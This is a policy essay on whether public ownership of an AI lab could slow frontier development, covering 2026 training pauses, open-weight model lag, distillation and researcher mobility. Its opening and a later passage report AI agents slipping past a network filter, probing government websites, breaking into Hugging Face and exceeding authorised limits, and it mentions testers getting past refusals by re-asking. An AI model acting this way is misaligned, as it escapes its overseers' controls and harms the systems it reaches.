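OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

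OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run slipped past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any operation in which they used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

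Rivals kept releasing models. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks after disclosing its own pause (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

OpenAI's sales do not seem to have suffered. The Business Times put its yearly revenue, projected from current sales, above $40 billion in mid-August (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion*, 2026). By 29 September it was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when it listed in November, less than three months after it disclosed its pause.

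OpenAI's ranking did slip. In early September, Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one score, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 53 each (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, 2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

None of this shows what effect the pauses had. They interrupted work on future models, while revenue came from models already on sale. The launch of Astra is a more obvious reason for the rise in OpenAI's income. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 within days of the incident that led to OpenAI's broader pause, so that pause is unlikely to explain why Opus 5.5 scored higher. Customers were also reacting to the accidents, and both companies held back at around the same time, so there is no similar firm that carried on as normal to compare them with.

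Companies may also choose pauses they can afford, whereas a public owner could order one that lasted much longer or came at a worse time. The episode shows at most that a leading developer can stop some training for a few weeks without an immediate collapse in sales.

### The argument over a common pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted restraint that did not depend on one firm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking global cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators permanent access like that of employees.

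Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details still needed work. These commitments were about access, and none obliged a company to slow down while others continued. Amodei expected that the perceived need to stay ahead of China would limit how far democracies could slow down, and he thought the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely.

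Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The example partly supports his case, because a company can hold back one faulty product without an agreement. It is weaker evidence about the pace of the whole field, since a firm that delays one release can keep training the next model.

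If the companies agreed on a common pace, most of the owned firm's disadvantage would disappear, at least against the rivals that joined. Anthropic has promised to try to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. An owned firm could help meet that condition but could not meet it alone.

The owner also has to want restraint. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, so a federal stake controlled by his administration might push a laboratory to go faster.

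### Ownership and safety in other industries

Power plants, hospitals and water utilities have much longer records than AI developers. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, whereas the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected both groups.

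Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary of the work, she reported falls in unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare (Hausman 2014). She attributed the improvement to the large amount of money that a reactor selling power at market prices loses when an accident shuts it down. Earlier research she cited found that output also rose by 10 percentage points, so reduced operation does not explain the improvement.

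Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, rechecked the result for emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their points in *Comment*. A cautious reading is that profit-seeking owners did not make the reactors measurably less safe, and may have made them safer.

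The sellers were themselves investor-owned utilities (Karney, 2019, *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*), so this was also not a comparison of public with private ownership. The sales changed what the owners stood to lose from an accident, which is useful evidence for the argument that safety can be profitable.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared public with private owners. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the US Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The comparison adjusted for differences such as facility size and local poverty.

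| Outcome | Facilities | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure to comply during the year | Power plants and hospitals | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Status as a high-priority violator | Power plants and hospitals | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations | Water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations | Water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
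| Any punishment after a violation | Power plants and hospitals | 1% less likely | No |
| Financial penalty after a violation | Power plants and hospitals | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a violation | Water utilities | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

These percentages are relative, except in the last row. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals failed to comply in a typical year, and public ownership raised the probability of noncompliance by only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air-pollution analysis to all facilities that must report to federal regulators, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

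They had expected the gap for political reasons. A private firm can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while the manager of a public utility may have to persuade elected officials to raise charges. Regulators gain little by fining a public body, because taxpayers or customers pay the fine, and regulators can rarely threaten to close it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, resisted environmental laws that impeded its Tellico Dam. After losing in court, it obtained an exemption for the dam through legislation.

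### What carries over to AI

The public bodies in Konisky and Teodoro's data were mostly local, and many supplied an essential service with little competition. A partly state-owned AI developer would have rivals, private shareholders and easier access to capital, so it should be better able to pay for compliance. Its public owner might also have bought the shares to improve safety, whereas a city owns a power plant mainly to get electricity.

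The regulator's problem applies more readily to AI developers. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, told Chalfant that a stake would create a "built-in conflict of interest" whenever the government considered a rule that might reduce the company's profits. A regulator might accept the owned firm's word that a model was safe, or hesitate to fine it. The owner's orders would then have to make up for weaker outside enforcement. Konisky mentioned privatisation, stronger incentives and help with compliance as possible remedies for public bodies, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

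How a state-owned company is managed may matter as much as who owns it. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites research on Indian states that moved their power plants into autonomous state-owned companies. Forced outages at the coal-fired plants fell by 25%. Reliability is only part of safety, but the result suggests that a public owner could set safety rules for a laboratory and leave the rest to its managers.

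Hausman thought her results depended on a strict regulator that could shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an accident costs the owner much less. She also warned that a plant close to permanent closure might skip repairs, because it has few future profits to protect. Similarly, if restraint left an owned AI developer close to failure, its managers would have more reason to cut corners on anything the owner had not specified.

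In both nuclear power and AI, frequent small accidents are a poor guide to the rare disaster that matters most. Hausman could not measure the risk of a nuclear catastrophe directly and assumed that it rose and fell with the smaller events. An AI developer could have an excellent record on leaked data and still be training a model that nobody could control.

### When each outcome is likely

An owned firm is most likely to lead on safety if its customers would themselves suffer from an accident and testing takes up a small part of a model's commercial life. It also needs to stay close enough to the frontier for rivals to want its methods. The public owner can help by paying for tests directly and by leaving enforcement to a regulator that has no interest in the share price.

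An owned firm is more likely to become a weaker competitor if better models arrive every few months, if customers can switch easily, and if the harm falls mainly on people who never bought the product. A long pause that applies regardless of what rivals do would be the hardest case, especially for a firm with large fixed payments for chips.

The main warning sign of an unfair advantage is that the firm's owner is also its largest customer and its regulator. Sales figures could help distinguish favouritism from trust. If foreign companies with no reason to please the government start choosing the owned firm, its reputation for safety is probably helping. If its sales grow only through public contracts, political backing is the more likely explanation.

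A single owned firm would probably have mixed results. It could lead in tests and security methods that rivals can copy cheaply, but lose business wherever caution means selling a less capable model or selling it late.

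## Foreign and open-weight developers beyond the owner's reach

Shares give an owner rights under the law of the country where the company is registered, but other governments can override those rights. An American fund that buys Alibaba's New York-listed shares owns part of a Cayman Islands company, which controls some of its Chinese businesses only through contracts. The staff, computers and models stay in China. Even if the fund could elect directors who wanted to delay a model, managers in China would have to follow a contrary order from Beijing. A friendlier government might allow the purchase, but it could also pass a law overruling the new owner.

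A public owner loses control of a model once its weights (the parameters that training produces) are published, even if it fully controls the developer. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help much, because anyone with the weights can often reverse it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times.

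### How far the followers trail

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared open-weight and closed models for the research organisation Epoch AI. They used an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The lag is roughly the time since closed models first reached the best open-weight model's current score.

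To measure hacking ability, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others suited to a security expert with ten years' experience. It also ran simulated attacks on company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | Followers | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
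| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The newest figure is the October one, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It may not mean that the gap has grown since AISI's tests, because the two organisations used different tasks. AISI's comparison suggests that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

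These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's score ranges for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overlap, at 148 to 159 and 155 to 166 respectively. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so they may be slightly more capable than its results suggest. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders. However, *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

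Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was stronger but still well behind leading American models. AISI and its US counterpart tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that leading American models, with their safeguards turned off, gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 did complete the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, and one success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

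### How long a pause the lead allows

If followers trail the leaders by *L* months, advance at the leaders' usual speed and learn nothing from them, a pause of *P* months by the leaders shrinks their lead to *L* − *P*. If the lead is four months, a three-month pause leaves the leaders one month ahead. A six-month pause leaves them two months behind, and from then on developers the public owner cannot direct have the most capable models.

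The four-month figure may be the wrong one for this calculation. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now) from a forward-looking one (how long the followers need to reach the leaders' present level). The forward-looking gap determines how long the leaders could pause before the followers caught up. The two gaps are equal only if the followers progress as fast as the leaders did.

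The best open models were 8 points behind on average in Epoch AI's scores, which allow a rough estimate of how long they would take to catch up during a pause. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, closing the gap would take six and a half months. Measured from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which scored 145.8 in July 2025, the gain is about 0.65 points a month, and closing the gap would take about a year. The lead might therefore survive a pause of more than four months, though three scores are thin evidence.

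For an owner with only one firm, however, the lead over open models hardly matters. The firm's nearest rivals are other American companies with closed models about as good as its own, so it could lose its place within weeks if it paused. The owner could use the four-to-seven-month lead only if every leading closed developer paused, which would require either much wider coverage or an agreement.

It also matters whether the firm pauses training or only release. These lags are measured between release dates, and a company may finish a model well before releasing it. If the owner delays a release but lets training continue, the firm keeps its technical lead and loses only sales. Such a delay would be enough to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it would not prevent an accident inside the laboratory.

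### What followers learn from leaders

Followers build on the leaders' research and can often work out what the leaders leave unpublished. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories produced their own within months.

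Copying methods is probably not enough to keep up with the leading developers, according to the essay. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The leaders can also copy useful ideas from the followers.

Distillation is probably more valuable to followers. A developer collects answers from a strong model and trains its own model on them, so it gets worked solutions without discovering them itself. Epoch AI's essay tentatively estimates that this can cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of several, but less than ten. DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a mathematics test. Of the smaller models trained on its answers, one with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% and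 one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Followers still need large-scale trial-and-error training to make a model good at long tasks.

Theft could be faster than either method. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A thief with trade secrets would still have development work to do, but one who copied a finished model's weights would eliminate the lag the same day.

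Distillation and copying have a less obvious effect on the pause calculation, because followers who depend on the leaders should slow down when the leaders stop. Let *v* be the leaders' normal speed and *u* the speed the followers could manage alone. Suppose the followers also learn in proportion to the capability gap *G*, so that their total speed is *u* + *sG*. While the lag is steady, both groups move at the same speed, so *u* + *sG* = *v*. Once the leaders stop, the gap closes quickly at first and then more slowly, because less remains to copy. The time until it closes is

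*T* = *L* × ln(1/*f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

where *f* = *u*/*v* is the share of the followers' normal speed that they could manage alone, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of speed that is the followers' own | Time to catch up if *L* is 4 months | Time to catch up if *L* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 75% | 4.6 months | 8.1 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 9.7 months |
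| 25% | 7.4 months | 12.9 months |
| 10% | 10.2 months | 17.9 months |

At 50%, followers who have just caught up would advance at half their former speed. This slowdown would be a positive spillover from the pause, but it requires all the leaders to stop. If one firm pauses while its closed rivals continue, the followers can learn from those rivals instead.

### Claims and evidence about distillation

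Nobody outside the laboratories has measured how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. The most detailed claims come from the companies whose models the followers allegedly copied.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic traced one campaign to Moonshot by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior staff. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours. If that is right, MiniMax depended on access to the newest model.

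Later figures were larger, with Anthropic linking more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of model distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". OpenAI made a further accusation against Moonshot at the end of that month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Moonshot has previously denied building its models this way.

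Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found independent evidence that distillation is common in China, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a similar way.

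These documents confirm the practice, which is legal and also common outside China, but not the covert campaigns or how much the leading Chinese models gained from them. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

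Two other pieces of evidence are suggestive. ByteDance's founder reportedly banned distillation and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 might be weak at hacking because it was trained on Claude's answers, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking.

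Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%. If its figures are right and the followers depend heavily on distillation, their progress should slow unless they find another source. They may already have found one. According to unnamed sources in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had looser defences. The article notes that nobody has independently published logs or training data to support this. If the sources are right, a public owner that protected one firm's model would send the distillers to a firm it did not own, which is a form of leakage.

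### The dispute over open models in July 2026

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning US policymakers about powerful open-weight models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that developers can't revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse once they have published a model's weights. OpenAI, which has published an open model itself, mainly objected to distillation and wanted a national framework for evaluating new models. Its spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

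David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules would protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if the government restricted free alternatives to their products. That is a good reason to check their evidence, but it does not rebut Amodei's argument, which AISI also makes even though it sells no models.

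Researchers and businesses had practical reasons to object. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and alter open models more freely. A company can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. Open models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

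The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of both kinds, called Chinese open models "excellent" and wanted American firms to be free to use them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but the US government had no detailed safety standards for American models at the time.

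The two sides also disagreed about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI called this argument overstated, pointing out that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

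Later evidence gives some support to Papadatos. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. This is a good reason to get fixes to users faster, but it does not justify restricting every open model, since many are too weak to produce such attacks.

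### What a public owner can still do

A public owner can make its own firms harder to steal from. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In September 2024, no AI company met even the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The fifth level is meant to stop a hostile state. The owner could have its directors approve spending to reach the higher levels even if it reduced profits.

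The same directors could require defences against distillation. According to Semafor, OpenAI looks for customers who score its models' answers, try to extract the models' reasoning or generate large amounts of training data. An owned firm could share these warning signs with its rivals, so that a distiller it had blocked could not simply open an account elsewhere. It could also restrict its most capable model to selected customers, though it would lose some revenue.

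Decisions about publishing are harder, because the openness that helps safety researchers also helps competitors. A sensible rule might be to publish safety methods, withhold methods that mainly increase capability, and release weights only when other open models are already about as capable, so that the release would add little danger. Outside researchers who need a stronger model could study its weights on the firm's computers.

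The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. If an owned firm lets hospitals, banks and software makers use a new model to find their own security weaknesses, they have perhaps four to seven months to fix them before criminals can download a similar model. The public owner could use its dividends to pay for the repairs, especially at organisations that cannot afford them. If all the leading developers then paused, the lag might be somewhat longer, because followers would have less to learn from them.

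### Agreements between states

Only a foreign laboratory's own government can reliably make it slow down. Belfield proposed an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check that each country regulates its frontier developers properly. The agency could eventually inspect data centres. A second treaty would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules, which would give governments a reason to join.

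Belfield thought this could work because frontier training needs enormous, visible data centres, and many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies. He acknowledged that better algorithms could weaken the plan. Distillation is a similar problem, because a laboratory that needs fewer chips loses less by staying outside. Belfield also expected such institutions to take years or decades to build.

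Talks between the United States and China have not come close to this. When US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. A US official cited by Reuters said the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Public ownership could make it easier for a state to carry out its side of an agreement with another country. A government that controlled a laboratory could admit foreign inspectors without first passing a law, and could slow the laboratory down for as long as the other country did the same. It would still need legislation, or the companies' consent, to make the same commitments for developers it did not own.

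## Researchers who move from constrained to unconstrained developers

A public owner can guard its firm's model weights, but the people who trained the model can resign and join a rival. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning they can use it but could not easily write it down. For example, an experienced engineer may notice within hours that a long training run is going wrong. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms gain know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that already have it.

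Researchers also remember failed methods that a published paper might leave out. Suppose a team tries five ways of stabilising a training run, at $2 million each, and only the fifth works. A rival that hires one member of the team can go straight to the fifth method and save $8 million.

Colleagues sometimes follow a researcher who moves. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon joined him, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The AlphaFold 2 paper lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have now left DeepMind.

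### Why researchers might leave, or come

A public owner might stop its firm from publishing methods that competitors could use. DeepMind had introduced similar restrictions for commercial reasons by April 2025, including a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Its ability to attract and keep staff weakened over the same period, and Zeki Data, whose figures Nolan reports, thinks the rules may have made it less appealing to research-minded people. If so, rules meant to keep methods inside the firm encouraged people who knew those methods to leave. The timing is weak evidence, though, because current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of stock in companies that had not yet gone public.

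Slower work could also push researchers to leave. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, according to Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The cut had nothing to do with safety, but researchers might react similarly if safety rules kept them from running experiments.

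Commercial pressure also drives researchers away. Mint's *Who is John Langford?* reports that Langford left Microsoft after it moved his research group into a division whose philosophy he described as "scaling, and aggressively not research". An owned firm that funded long-term research while its largest training runs were on hold might appeal to people like him.

Other researchers care about an employer's safety record. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, then resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of playing with people's lives, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) îndepărtează trei cercetători*. An owned firm with a better record might be able to hire researchers who leave for that reason. This would make the owned firm safer, but its rivals would become more dangerous because they would lose the employees most likely to object to a reckless release.

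### How a compelled stake could reduce pay

Public ownership could make a firm's pay less attractive even if the owner never asked for more caution. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would collect a 50% tax from covered companies in newly issued shares. Whenever a company later issued shares to anyone else, including employees, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury.

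Suppose a company with 100 shares issues another 100 to the Treasury. If it later grants 10 shares to its staff, it has to issue 10 more to the Treasury, which brings the total to 220. The staff then own 10/220 of the company, or 4.5%. At a company the bill doesn't cover, the same grant would bring the total to 110, and the staff would own 10/110, or 9.1%.

| | Uncovered firm, 10 shares to staff | Covered firm, 10 shares to staff | Covered firm, 22.2 shares to staff |
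|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 9.1% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Other private shareholders | 90.9% | 45.5% | 40.9% |
| Treasury | – | 50% | 50% |

The covered firm could match its rival by granting 22.2 shares. Doubling the grant to 20 would not quite be enough, because the extra shares also enlarge the total. The other private shareholders would bear the cost. Their stake would fall from 50% to 40.9%, an 18% loss, compared with 9% at the uncovered firm.

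The covered firm could also close the gap with cash. If both companies were worth $11 billion, the staff would get stock worth $500 million at the covered firm and $1 billion at the other, so the covered firm would need to add a $500 million bonus. A company that sets its grants in dollars would hand out more shares.

Share awards that a company has already promised are harder to fix. The bill counts shares when the company delivers them, regardless of when it promised them. Suppose a researcher will receive shares only after staying two more years. Once the Treasury has its half, those shares are worth about half as much, so a rival could compensate the researcher for giving them up at half the previous cost. The researcher could also start a new laboratory, which would be outside the bill until its yearly AI revenue passed $200 million.

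### Movement between laboratories in 2025 and 2026

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many employees were still at each laboratory two years after joining. Zeki Data used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies to count hires and departures among research and engineering staff.

| Laboratory | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki Data) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki Data) |
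|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | – |

The hiring ratios are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left.

A fast-growing company has a high ratio of hires to departures even if many people leave, so the ratios exaggerate the differences in loyalty. Dividing the growth rate by the ratio minus one gives departures as a share of staff at the start of the year, roughly 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. The calculation is crude because it combines ratios for 2025 with average growth since 2022, but it agrees with SignalFire's ranking of the two.

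According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped, but so may its rapidly rising value, and these figures don't show how much either contributed.

In summer 2025 Mark Zuckerberg made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple to staff Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, according to OODA Loop, a news and analysis site. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to match the highest offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He said his employees were staying anyway. An owned firm might also keep many of its people without matching such offers, though this would probably be harder if its shares were not rising as quickly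 as Anthropic's.

Most leavers stay in the industry. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If a public owner had controlled only DeepMind, at least 60% of the people it lost would have joined a large rival beyond its control. Others crossed borders, since Zeki Data named France's Mistral AI as one of the two main beneficiaries of DeepMind's shrinking share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Anthropic and OpenAI also recruit more people from Google than from any other company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a technology newsletter.

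Some researchers who leave start their own laboratories. A public owner cannot plan for these because they do not exist when it buys its shares. David Silver, who led work on DeepMind's game-playing systems, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $5.1 billion. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop. If an unpopular restriction made a whole team leave, investors would probably be willing to fund its new laboratory.

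These departures show how easily researchers move and where they go, but none isolates the effect of safety restrictions. Nobody has yet measured how many researchers would leave because a public owner had slowed their firm down.

### What studies of non-competes found

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for a period after leaving, typically one or two years. Economists have used changes in non-compete law to study what happens when skilled workers cannot change jobs freely.

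The best-known study uses a legal change that Michigan made by mistake. In 1985 the state repealed several old antitrust laws, including one that banned non-competes. Lawmakers' written analyses of the reform did not mention non-competes, and a lawyer active at the time recalled, "We backed our way into it." In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) used patent records to follow 98,468 inventors who had patented before the repeal, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that continued to restrict non-competes. They counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. Then they compared the change in mobility in Michigan with the change in the other states, the same kind of comparison Hausman made for nuclear reactors.

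Marx and Fleming later reported in *Non-compete Agreements* that mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the other states. People with highly specialised skills were twice as likely to stay with their employer. The result held after the researchers allowed for the troubles of Michigan's car industry, but the method misses anyone who changes jobs without patenting again. AI researchers are specialists, so a non-compete might deter them from moving more than it deters the average inventor.

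Non-competes can push people out of an industry even when no employer sues. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition and found that a quarter of those who changed jobs after signing a non-compete also left the industry, though no former employer had sued any of them. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical workers became more likely to switch industry after Michigan's change, and that those who switched earned less.

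Non-compete agreements also drove some inventors out of Michigan. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) measured how often an inventor's next patent showed a move to a new employer in a state that did not enforce non-competes. After Michigan changed its law, the rate rose from 0.24% to 0.32% there and fell from 0.20% to 0.13% in the comparison states. Among Michigan inventors with an above-average number of collaborators, it rose from 0.21% to 0.51%. The effect remained when moves to California were excluded, and it did not appear in a test that treated Ohio as if it had changed its law. A public owner that used non-competes to keep researchers could therefore lose the well-connected ones it most wanted to keep.

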